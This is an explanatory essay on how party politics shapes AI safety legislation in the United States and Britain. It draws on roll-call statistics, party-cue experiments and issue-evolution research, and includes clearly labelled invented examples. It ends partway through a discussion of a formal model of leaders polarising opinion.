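# Party politics and AI safety legislation in the United States and the United Kingdom

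## What makes legislation partisan

AI safety legislation places legal duties on companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have debated such laws since about 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. They disagree over which duties are worth the cost, as with any regulation. In Washington, many have also begun to divide along party lines, with Democrats mostly pressing for rules and Republican leaders mostly resisting them. American bills that split the parties this way rarely become law.

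The duties themselves are fairly modest so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington policy institute, compares six state bills with the European Union's code of practice, the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. All of them include four duties. A developer must write a safety framework, a document on the severe harms its models might cause and its plans for preventing them; publish that framework, often with commercial secrets removed; check its models for dangerous capabilities; and put safeguards in place. Nearly all the texts add protection for a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Many also require prompt reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Legislators still argue about two stronger measures. Illinois's bill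 requires developers to hire outside evaluators, while New York and California dropped that duty from their final texts. The other measure is a "kill switch", the means to shut a model down completely. It was among the most disputed parts of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the newer state bills leave it out, but members of Congress have since revived the idea.

### Reading a vote

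There is partisan conflict over a measure when most of one party backs it and most of another opposes it. A headline about "support from both parties" can hide how many members of each party backed the measure. Suppose a 100-seat chamber, with 56 members from Party A and 44 from Party B, votes on four bills by simple majority.

| Invented bill | Party A (56) | Party B (44) | Total | Result | Partisan conflict? | Cross-party vote? |
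|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 56 yes, 0 no | 2 yes, 42 no | 58–42 | Passes | Yes | No |
| Farm | 27 yes, 29 no | 21 yes, 23 no | 48–52 | Fails | No | Yes |
| Housing | 56 yes, 0 no | 14 yes, 30 no | 70–30 | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| Roads | 50 yes, 6 no | 30 yes, 14 no | 80–20 | Passes | No | Yes |

A cross-party vote is one in which substantial numbers from more than one party support a bill. Americans, who have two main parties, call it bipartisan. The farm bill had cross-party support even though it lost, because nearly half of each party voted for it. Perhaps members from rural seats voted one way and members from cities the other, which is a common kind of disagreement in legislatures. The tax bill's sponsors can truthfully say that members of both parties voted for it, but two defectors out of 44 are too few to make the vote bipartisan.

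How many votes count as "substantial" is a judgement call. *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*, from the University of Virginia's Miller Center, gives two workable thresholds. A law is strongly bipartisan if majorities of both parties voted for it, and bipartisan in more than a token way if at least 10% of the minority party did. The roads bill is strongly bipartisan, while the tax bill, with votes from 5% of Party B, meets neither threshold. The housing bill falls between the two, since most of Party B opposed it but about a third voted for it. By the Miller Center's figures, 90% of important laws since 2012 won votes from at least a tenth of the minority party and 64% won a majority of it, so roughly a quarter fell between the thresholds as the housing bill does.

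Congress can split along party lines on most recorded votes and still pass most of its laws with support from both parties. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) reports that party-against-party votes made up 85.3% of recorded votes in 2025, the highest share since Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covers Congress, began counting them in 1953. The previous record was 74.6% in 2023. Yet the Miller Center found that more than 80% of the laws enacted between 2012 and 2022 passed with majorities of both parties in favour. Congressional Quarterly counts every recorded vote, and on a nomination it includes both the vote to end debate and the vote to confirm. Nominations accounted for 338 of the 577 party-line votes that Senate Republicans won in 2025. The Miller Center counted only bills that became law, and most bills that split the parties do not. The 2025 tax law was an exception, passing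 without a single Democratic vote.

The political scientist Frances Lee argued in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that senators of the two parties often fight over matters on which liberals and conservatives broadly agree, because they are competing for power. According to the Wilson Center's *Are Committed Ideologues Making Governing Impossible?*, she found that little more than half of the party votes in the Senate were ideological, while well over a third concerned procedure, good-government causes or presidential priorities with no ideological content. Which votes count as ideological is open to argument.

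Lee's findings on presidents are harder to explain as an effect of labelling. Her article *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found the parties further apart on whatever the president championed, even after controlling for the content of the issue. Members of the president's party gain when he succeeds, while members of the other party gain little and may lose. Lee also told an interviewer in Fitch's *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy* that a minority that expects to win the next election has little reason to compromise now. If she is right, the parties could split over AI without any deep difference of principle about it.

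### Distance and dislike

Polarisation means growing distance between the positions of the parties, and legislators can polarise without their voters doing so. Mehlhaff's *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* defines mass polarisation as the division of public opinion and political society into tightly knit and highly differentiated groups. Political scientists dispute how far Americans have polarised on policy. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) presents both sides without choosing between them. Some scholars point out that the gap between where ordinary Democrats and Republicans place themselves ideologically nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004. Others reply that the median citizen is still a centrist on most issues.

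It is much clearer that the two sides like each other less than they used to. Iyengar and colleagues call this affective polarisation. Surveys usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from about 23 points in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mainly because people became colder towards the other party, although it narrowed slightly after 2012. *Affective Polarization in the American Public* (Druckman and Levy, 2021) also reports a marked increase over two decades.

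Partisan dislike also affects behaviour, at least in experiments. In a study that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose which of two high-school students should get a college scholarship. About 80% in each party picked the student from their own party. Even when the other student had clearly better grades, the probability of choosing that student never rose above 30%. Some of this dislike may be a dislike of politics in general. When researchers asked people about a child marrying into the other party, they objected much less if told that the future spouse rarely talked about politics.

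Iyengar and colleagues note that this kind of hostility can grow even while the parties' supporters move closer on the issues. A Democrat and a Republican might both want independent tests of frontier models, yet each might distrust a testing bill from the other party.

### Congress and Parliament

Americans elect their president, 435 representatives and 100 senators separately, so different parties can control the presidency, the House and the Senate. A bill must pass both chambers, and the president can veto it unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override. Most legislation also needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise block it with a filibuster. Republicans fell short of 60 seats even when they won control of the Senate in 2024, as Sullivan (2024) reported in *Trump's Republicans win control of US Senate, make gains in House*.

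Party leaders in Congress have few ways to punish members who vote against the party. In 2025, according to Roll Call, the Texas Democrat Henry Cuellar opposed his party on 35.9% of the House's party-line votes, and the Pennsylvania Republican Brian Fitzpatrick opposed his on 18.9%. A group of Republicans repeatedly voted down the procedural motions that open debate on their own leaders' bills. Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, recalled a time when "there were consequences" for doing that. House Republicans still voted with their party about 95% of the time on party-line votes. Lee would attribute much of that unity to their shared stake in winning the next election, which holds a party together without much need for punishment.

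In the United Kingdom, voters elect only the House of Commons. The party with a majority there forms the government, its leader becomes prime minister, and ministers sit in Parliament and vote on their own bills. Each party issues its members with a whip, an instruction on how to vote. A member who defies it on an important vote risks being suspended from the parliamentary party and losing any chance of becoming a minister. The House of Lords, whose members are mostly appointed, revises bills and can delay them, but the Commons can usually overrule it in the end.

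A split between the parties usually stops a bill in Congress, but a British government with a large majority can pass a divisive bill on its own members' votes. Under such a government, the hard part for anyone who wants AI legislation is persuading ministers to introduce a bill.

### Who governs in December 2026

President Donald Trump is a Republican, and Republicans control both chambers of Congress until January 2027. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). They will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026), and an early count gave them more than 250 seats in the House (National Law Review, *2026 Midterm Election*, 2026).

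So the new Senate has the same split as the invented chamber above, but the tax bill's 58 votes would not overcome a Senate filibuster. A united Democratic party needs four Republicans to reach 60. Four out of 44 is 9%, which the Miller Center would class as token support. Recruiting exactly four may be difficult in practice. James Curry and Frances Lee argue in the Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government* that the parties are now so cohesive that a majority can seldom win over just a few opponents by bargaining, and that bills tend to pass by large bipartisan majorities or not at all.

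If every senator voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 67 Senate votes, including 11 from Republicans, and dozens of Republican votes in the House. Trump has said he will become "Mr. Veto", although he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". NPR notes that the two parties will still have to work together on some bills, including the 12 that fund the government each year.

In Britain, Labour governs under Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He took office without a general election, and the next need not come until 2029. Labour had 403 of the 650 seats in the Commons when he took over, as AP's *Andy Burnham is declared leader of Britain's Labour Party* (2026) reported, but it regularly trailed Reform UK, a right-wing, anti-immigration party, in the polls. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) traces Burnham's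 late change of mind on AI to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. He has promised to push for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

### Voters and their representatives

Voters in more than one party are uneasy about AI. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, a share too large to come from one party's supporters alone. Holding that view does not mean backing any particular law, but the public mood does favour rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a public that overwhelmingly wants the government to make human control of AI a priority.

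In Congress, by contrast, the Republicans who have led both chambers for two years have focused mostly on supporting innovation, and Democrats intend to turn to safeguards once they take over, according to AP. Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a post-election survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes seven plans for the safety of frontier models, one of which had a Republican as its lead sponsor. The firm was writing about what a Democratic Congress might do, so its selection probably leans toward Democratic plans.

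The only Republican plan, the FRONTIER Act, is substantial. Jay Obernolte of California introduced it in June 2026, and by November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Senators from both parties still vote together on related issues. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also shield electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Republicans then held 53 seats and Democrats 47, so at least 20 Democrats and 26 Republicans must have voted yes. No similar vote has yet imposed binding safety duties on frontier AI companies, although most of the voters who elected these senators want the government to keep the technology under control.

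## How party cues shape opinions

Few of the voters who want the government to control AI have read a bill on the subject, but they can form an opinion of one within seconds if they learn which party supports it. Political scientists call information about where a party or its leader stands a "party cue" when people use it to form their own views. Elites, who give these cues, are people whose public positions others follow, such as party leaders, legislators, commentators and heads of companies.

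If these cues are weak, Democratic and Republican voters could go on agreeing about AI even while their leaders disagree. If they are strong, they could end the present agreement, which may only reflect that many voters haven't yet heard their party's position.

### From a speech to a survey answer

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). As Afzal and Omosun (2025) summarise it in *Who Gets to Come In*, the account starts from the idea that people depend on elites in government and the media for their political views, rather than working through complex issues on their own.

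In Zaller's account, a person first has to receive a message, which depends on how much attention they pay to politics. Then they accept or reject it. People reject messages that clash with their loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, which often means knowing who sent the message. When a pollster calls, they seldom have a finished opinion, so they answer from whatever comes to mind, and recent messages come to mind most easily.

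The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. In an example with invented figures, Democratic leaders argue for a bill. Republican voters who ignore politics have a 10% chance of hearing the argument and, because they don't know whose it is, an 80% chance of accepting it if they hear it, so 8% change their minds. Those who follow politics closely have a 90% chance of hearing it and a 10% chance of accepting it, so 9% change their minds. Those in between have a 50% chance of each, so 25% change their minds. Moderately attentive people are the easiest for the other side to persuade.

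People tend to accept messages from their own party, so the most attentive partisans absorb the most of them. Zaller argued that attentive people in both parties drift towards the shared position when elites agree, and divide more than less attentive people when elites disagree. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes the same pattern, in which college-educated Democrats and Republicans tend to differ more than less-educated ones do when leaders publicly disagree.

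Zaller's last step is a reason to interpret polls on AI carefully. Someone who has hardly thought about frontier models might base their answer on a film, a headline about a cyberattack or a friend's lost job. That answer can be sincere and still change within weeks.

### Shortcut or loyalty

One explanation for why people accept cues from their own party is that it saves effort. Researchers who take this view describe people as "cognitive misers" who collect only as much information as they think they need to decide. A voter who usually agrees with Democrats about regulation can guess that she would agree with them about a bill on AI testing, and she will often be right. Afzal and Omosun report that cues work best on complex issues and on people who know little about the subject. AI regulation is complex, and many people know little about it.

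The other explanation is loyalty to a group. People want to share their group's views, so they interpret a policy in whatever way fits those views. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching one chosen in advance, such as one that agrees with the person's party.

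Which explanation is right matters to anyone promoting a bill. If people use cues to save effort, clear information about the bill should make them rely on the cue less. Loyal partisans, however, would interpret the same information in their party's favour.

### Welfare plans with the party labels switched

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported the best-known experiments on party cues in *Party Over Policy* (2003). For the first, he recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who felt strongly about welfare, and told them that he was studying memory for current events. Each read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, $2,000 in food stamps, job training and two years of college tuition. The harsh version offered $250 a month and partial medical insurance, with a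 lifetime limit of 18 months. Both were extreme compared with real American programmes.

Cohen also varied which party appeared to support the plan. Some reports put support at 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, and others reversed the figures. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Plan and its supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
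|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals gave their highest rating to a harsh plan with Democratic support, and conservatives gave theirs to a generous plan with Republican support. When asked what had shaped their views, the students gave more weight to the details of the proposal (5.71 out of 7) than to the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican (3.25).

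In a second experiment, 54 liberal students preferred the generous welfare plan when no party was named, rating it 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. When the plans were labeled with a party, they rated a harsh Democratic plan 5.00 and a generous Republican one 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party just as closely as the rest.

In a third experiment, Cohen showed 31 conservative students both plans side by side. Those who saw the party labels reversed their preference, even though they reported reading just as closely as those who saw no labels and remembered about as many details.

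In the fourth experiment, Cohen gave 49 liberal students a report on a job-training programme of a kind that liberals tend to like, and some copies added that Democrats opposed it. Average support was 3.67 among students who read that addition, compared with 4.97 among those who didn't. Students then wrote editorials that they believed would reach policymakers. Of those who hadn't been told of the Democrats' opposition, 76% wrote in favour, while 71% of those who had been told wrote against. Students who knew of the opposition also pictured the programme differently, thinking more about menial work and low pay and less about good wages and useful skills.

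Cohen thinks this happens because group identity affects what people take a policy to be. I think it also fits the idea that people use party positions as a shortcut for judging policies, better than he allows. A liberal who hears that Democrats oppose a jobs programme has some reason to suspect that the jobs are bad.

The size of these effects needs some discounting. Cohen picked students with strong party attachments, and his first experiment used the answers of only 72 of them, nine in each of eight conditions. A party split of 95% to 10% is also about as strong as a cue can be. He expected cues to matter less where a policy's merits are plain or where party has no bearing on the subject, such as the choice of kitchenware. AI legislation is more open to party cues. Hardly anyone knows what an independent audit of a frontier model would involve, so a party has plenty of room to shape how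 people see it.

### A cue's effect and an older disagreement

When a poll finds that Democrats and Republicans disagree on a policy, the gap may come from party cues, or the two groups may have disagreed before any leader spoke. A survey experiment can separate these explanations. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans about a bill that would require safety tests for frontier models. They randomly split each group in half. One half reads only a description of the bill. The other half also learns that Democratic leaders support the bill and Republican leaders oppose it.

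| Share in favour (invented) | No party named | Party positions named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 76% | +6 |
| Republicans | 58% | 46% | −12 |
| Gap between them | 12 points | 30 points | +18 |

Of the 30-point gap, 12 points were there before the leaders spoke and the cue added 18. An ordinary poll taken afterwards would show only the total, so a journalist might credit all of it to the leaders. With 500 people in each cell, the margin of error on the 18 points is about 8 either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 26. With Cohen's nine people in each cell, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

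The 12 points also need careful interpretation. Some people in the first column may already know where their leaders stand, so earlier cues may have caused part of the older disagreement. The experiment measures only the effect of one more reminder.

Some disagreement over AI predates the open conflict of 2025 and 2026. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Republican local officials were less supportive than Democratic ones of regulating the deployment of AI and of stronger antitrust policy. The gap did not grow measurably between the two years. These officials may have applied their general views on regulation to a new subject, as Cohen's students did when he named no party.

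People's views on issues can also shape which party they identify with, and *Policy basis of group sentiments* cites evidence of this for culture-war issues. A voter who cares enough about AI might change their opinion of a party before their opinion of AI, although few people seem to care that much yet.

### Whether arguments still work

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus asked Americans about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. Participants read stronger or weaker arguments for and against. Some saw no party positions, some read that the parties took opposite sides but were not far apart, and some read that the parties were deeply polarised. Including control groups, the study had 26 conditions, the smallest with 44 people.

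According to Pate and colleagues, participants moved towards their party's side only when the parties appeared polarised. This applied both to their opinions on the policy and to which arguments they judged strong. When the parties appeared closer together, participants relied on the quality of the arguments. Druckman and his co-authors found that polarisation also made people more confident in opinions that rested less on substance.

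An experiment on a real 2007 energy law had similar results. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook found that participants agreed with their party more when told they would later have to justify their party affiliation, but not when asked to justify their opinion of the law. Party-driven reasoning also changed when some members of each party supported the law, but not when both parties solidly supported it.

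In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested whether a message becomes less persuasive when people learn that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, takes the opposite view. Their study covered 24 policies and used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence, with about 4,500 American participants.

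The researchers wanted to know whether party loyalty stops people from responding to arguments. Suppose that in the invented survey, a good argument for the testing bill raises support among Republicans from 58% to 64% when nobody mentions a party. Among Republicans who know that their leaders oppose the bill, support starts at 46%. If loyalty stops them from responding to the argument, support stays near 46%. If they treat the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence, support rises to about 52%.

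Tappin and his co-authors found the second pattern. The leaders' positions changed people's attitudes, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well with an opposing cue as without one. Rand writes in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that this held across issues, demographic groups and types of leader cue, and that minds change "only a little bit at a time". Brailey and Kelly (2024) re-ran the analysis with additional checks in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same result.

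The study by Tappin and colleagues is probably the better guide to a typical issue, because it covers so many issues. But its participants learned only their leader's position. Outside a survey, leaders and friendly media also give reasons and keep repeating that the other party is wrong. The polarised condition in Druckman's experiment is closer to this. Either way, an advocate of AI legislation could expect good arguments to win over some Republicans even if a Republican president opposed it, but fewer than if the president had kept quiet.

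### Following a president

In most surveys, party and ideology are hard to separate because most Republicans also call themselves conservative. Trump made it possible to separate them because he had taken both liberal and conservative policy positions. In *Does Party Trump Ideology*, Barber and Pope (2018) attributed real statements of both kinds to him and recorded whether people agreed. Strong Republicans and people who approved of Trump were among the most likely to accept his position, whether it was liberal or conservative. So were self-described conservatives, who would be expected to reject the liberal statements if they judged policies by ideology.

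People with little political knowledge were also especially likely to follow the cue. This seems to conflict with the finding that educated partisans divide the most, and with Cohen's finding that knowledge made no difference. Zaller's model suggests an explanation for the first conflict. In everyday life, people who ignore politics miss most cues, so attentive people end up further apart. In an experiment, everyone receives the cue, and those who know least have the least reason to reject it. Cohen's students were all committed partisans, which may be why knowledge hardly mattered among them.

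Afrouzi and Arteaga asked how much of a leader's influence comes from the speaker and how much from the words. Their participants listened to speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Trump, or to the same words read by an actor. Hearing the president himself increased a speech's influence only when he delivered an unexpected message to people in his own party. A president may therefore have the most influence over his voters on subjects where they do not yet know his view, because repeating what they already expect may add little. Voters have had time to learn Trump's position on AI, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties' opinions of AI companies, roughly equal in 2024, differed widely by May 2026.

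### When real parties change their minds

In experiments, researchers tell people about a party cue and measure their response minutes later. To learn whether parties change opinions in ordinary life, they need a party that reverses its position, preferably while a survey is already under way.

In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard surveyed the same Danes five times around two sudden party reversals, one on unemployment benefits and the other on early retirement. Supporters of the parties that switched changed their own opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position went against what they had said before. Because the surveys followed the same people, the change cannot come from people joining or leaving the party. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Němčok,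 Wass and Vesa found a similar shift in Finland around two welfare reforms, with voters moving towards measures that their preferred parties had initiated.

These results are harder to dismiss than Cohen's because people who received benefits, or expected to, had money at stake in the policy. But a governing party that reverses itself also explains why, and supporters may have found the explanation convincing. This kind of survey cannot fully separate the effect of the leader's position from the effect of the leader's argument for it.

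British voters also respond to party cues, though unevenly. Ted Brader, Joshua Tucker and Dominik Duell ran experiments in Britain, Hungary and Poland, published as *Which Parties Can Lead Opinion?* (2013). People followed their party more closely when it was in opposition or had a consistent ideological image. Older parties also seemed to have more influence, but not once the researchers accounted for the other two factors. Governing parties have to compromise and sometimes fail, which blurs what they stand for. If this still holds, Labour ministers will have a harder time persuading their own voters on AI than a clearly defined opposition party would have persuading its own.

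### Where cues lose force

Cue effects vary a great deal from issue to issue. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* lists several strong effects. Seth Hill and Gregory Huber, for instance, found that people who learn how the parties divided on a vote in Congress change their own positions to match their side. In other cases, cues did little. Kevin Mullinix (2016) tested opinions on tax cuts and an education bill, and found that they depended on whether the proposal affected the participant directly, as well as on what the parties said and how divided they were.

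Information can also affect opinion alongside party cues. In an earlier experiment on 4,019 American adults, Berinsky asked about a hypothetical military intervention in South Korea. Public support was 12% to 22% higher when both parties were united in favor of intervening than when both were united against it. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties had a smaller effect, between 5% and 12%.

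More recently, the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people relied less on party cues when given clear information about policies. Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). The effect of information favours the shortcut explanation, since loyal partisans should have been able to reason around the details. The lack of effect from encouragement is consistent with Cohen's finding that effort alone does not protect people from party influence.

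Endorsements and information can affect opinion on the same subject very differently, as research on vaccines shows. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that in October 2020 an endorsement by Trump raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. By April 2021, when most willing people had presumably been vaccinated, endorsements from Obama and Biden put off unvaccinated people in both parties, which surprised the researchers. Facts about how well vaccines and boosters worked, by contrast, increased willingness to get them by similar amounts among everyone from strong Democrats to strong Republicans.

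A leader's public endorsement of an AI bill could therefore win over the leader's own voters but lose others who had no objection until they heard who backed it. Information about what the bill requires carries less of that risk, but it spreads more slowly, and few voters look for it.

### Colleagues as cues

Legislators, like voters, need shortcuts, because a member of Congress casts hundreds of votes a year, on subjects from fisheries to semiconductors, and cannot study most of them. Donald Matthews and James Stimson interviewed members of the House for *Yeas and Nays* (1975) and found that, on an unfamiliar bill, a member typically looks to a colleague who knows the subject and shares the member's general outlook. Often this is someone from the same party on the committee that wrote the bill. John Kingdon's *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973), also based on interviews, found that fellow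 members were among the strongest influences on a vote.

Legislators get better cues from their colleagues than most voters get. Members deal with each other for years, so a colleague who gives misleading advice will lose influence, and anyone with doubts can ask the colleague directly. But members mostly choose advisers who already think as they do, which reinforces party lines on subjects the parties have fought over for decades. On a new subject, a single respected specialist's position can spread through much of a party before its leaders have taken a view.

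Interviews cannot prove that a colleague caused a member's vote, since two members with the same outlook might have voted alike anyway. Adam Zelizer avoided this problem in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) by offering policy briefings to randomly chosen members of a state legislature. Positions spread from members who received them to colleagues who shared their offices.

Few members of Congress know much about frontier AI, so the handful who do could have unusual influence. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, which makes him an obvious person for other Republicans to consult. Co-sponsors from both parties also give undecided members on either side someone they trust to ask. The final vote is then a cue for voters. Hill and Huber's result implies that voters who hear that the parties split over a bill will tend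 to split over it too.

### Party cues on AI regulation

There appears to be no published experiment that tells randomly chosen people where a party stands on AI regulation and then measures what they think of it. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), in which researchers told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, then asked about AI regulation and an immediate halt to the development of powerful systems. The study varied which party had misused AI, so a person could be angry at a party without learning anything about its policy. In a group of 1,477 people who rated Republicans far more warmly than Democrats, 41% supported a halt.

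Other surveys offer only indirect evidence, and it conflicts. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers Germany and the United States. Supporters of the German Greens and of the Democrats were more likely than others to favour all four forms of AI moderation in the survey, including moderation for safety and to reduce bias. The paper notes that this matches what the parties' leaders say, and suggests that the leaders helped to shape these opinions. They may have, but people who already worry about bias and online abuse are also more likely to support those parties in the first place. In the seven countries covered by *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), political ideology had no bearing on whether people thought that AI requires regulation. However, party cues have the least influence on questions like this one, which was very general and mentioned no party.

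The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* showed American voters quotations about AI from prominent people, in random order and with the names removed, so that they would judge the message alone. It did not show a second random group the same quotations with the names attached, which would have measured how the names affected voters' judgments.

Solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a fair comparison for AI because it is also an unfamiliar technology with uncertain risks. In an experiment reported in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, messages from sources in their own party raised the share of Democrats who wanted both geoengineering and emissions cuts by three points, from 62% to 65%. Republicans' preferences hardly changed. But most participants already had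 a position on climate change, and their party had held one for years. People have had much less time to form settled opinions about AI, so cues from party leaders may well change those opinions more.

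## How a new issue becomes a party issue

Voters can follow a party's cue only if the party has taken a position, and on most subjects it has none that anybody notices. Legislators settle fishing quotas and patent rules every year with little public attention. In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) asked how an obscure subject comes to divide two parties for decades. They called this process issue evolution and used racial desegregation as their example.

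### Leaders divide first

In 1945 Republicans in Congress were more liberal on desegregation than Democrats, many of whom represented the segregated South. By 1980 Democrats were the more liberal party on race, and even southern Democrats were less conservative than Republicans as a whole. Carmines and Stimson scored each party's votes in Congress for every year in between and compared the scores with surveys of voters, to see whether Congress or voters had moved first.

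Senators divided by party on race before voters did. The 1958 elections replaced racially liberal northern Republicans with liberal Democrats, and the parties' average positions on race in the Senate began to shift in 1959. In 1960, when a survey asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 55.9% saw no difference, 22.7% said the Democrats and 21.3% said the Republicans. Voters' own opinions on race began to line up with their party only in about 1963, when the Kennedy administration took up the civil rights movement's programme. Over the whole period, voters trailed the Senate by about four years and the House by about two.

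During that delay, voters must see that the parties differ, and they must care enough about the difference to like one party more and the other less. In Carmines and Stimson's statistical model, seeing a difference affected party alignment only through those feelings. In their later book on the subject, *Issue Evolution* (1989), they also gave an important role to party activists, who notice the change among leaders early and make it visible to everyone else.

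Leaders cannot choose which of their disputes will spread this way. They send out many signals and voters ignore most of them, so Carmines and Stimson compared the process to natural selection. Hardly anyone could have predicted which issues would last, even though those issues look inevitable afterwards.

Their evidence covers one issue over 36 years, with surveys at best every two years, so the four-year lag is rough. In *Racial Realignment* (2016), Eric Schickler disputes the order of events. He argues that ordinary Democrats and state parties in the North had begun to embrace civil rights by the 1940s, and that national leaders were catching up with them. Leaders probably have more room to move first on a subject like AI, since no mass movement has spent decades campaigning on it.

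American voters have started to shift on AI, but the gap between the parties is still small. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021. By June 2026, it was 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Nearly all the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely changed. We would expect this pattern if the people closest to each party's leaders were moving first, but Pew asked about AI in daily life, not about laws.

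### Which party owns AI

Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when the public habitually trusts it more than its rival on that issue. Ownership gives the party a reason to talk about the issue and its rival a reason to avoid it. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) asked 1,086 adults in June 2026 which party does a better job on each of 28 issues.

| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Both about the same | Not sure |
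|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 46% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Artificial intelligence | 17% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Crime | 29% | 37% | 20% | 14% |
| The military | 28% | 36% | 21% | 16% |

Two-thirds of adults answered "not sure" or "about the same" on AI, more than on any other subject. A third gave one of those answers on the environment.

Polls in September then disagreed. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a Republican lead of 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll, which the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal noted was within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents sided with Democrats on AI. In October, few Americans told AP-NORC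 that either party had an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Much of the disagreement may come from the questions. Many people who are pressed to name a party will fall back on the one they usually vote for, while YouGov's "about the same" option lets them avoid naming one.

An issue that no party owns doesn't have to become partisan. Political scientists use the term "valence issues" for subjects like crime and aircraft safety, where nearly everyone wants the same result and parties compete over who can deliver it. Keeping AI under human control looks like one, since hardly any voters want the opposite. But parties can still fight hard over valence issues because each wants the credit. If one party came to own AI safety, its opponents would have less reason to help it pass a bill.

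### Why a leader might want a divided public

Carmines and Stimson explain how a division spreads but say little about whether a leader gains from it. Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* (2025) models that incentive formally. In the model, a leader needs the support of half the public to carry out a policy. She can move opinion, but the effort required rises steeply the further she moves it, and she doesn't know which policy she will want next year.

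Suppose, with invented numbers, that a political leader must spend 1 unit of resources to shift 10% of the public and 4 units to shift 20%, and that getting her way on a policy is worth 10 units to her. Today she favours a law that 70% of people support, but there is an even chance that next year she will want to scrap it, which would require bringing support down to 50%. If she leaves opinion alone now, she should expect to spend 2 units on average. If she spends 1 unit now to bring support down to 60%, a reversal would take only 1 more, and her expected total is 1.5. She therefore does better by weakening support for a law she likes. In Kunievsky's model, a single leader only ever moves opinion towards an even split, and does so faster when persuasion takes fewer resources.

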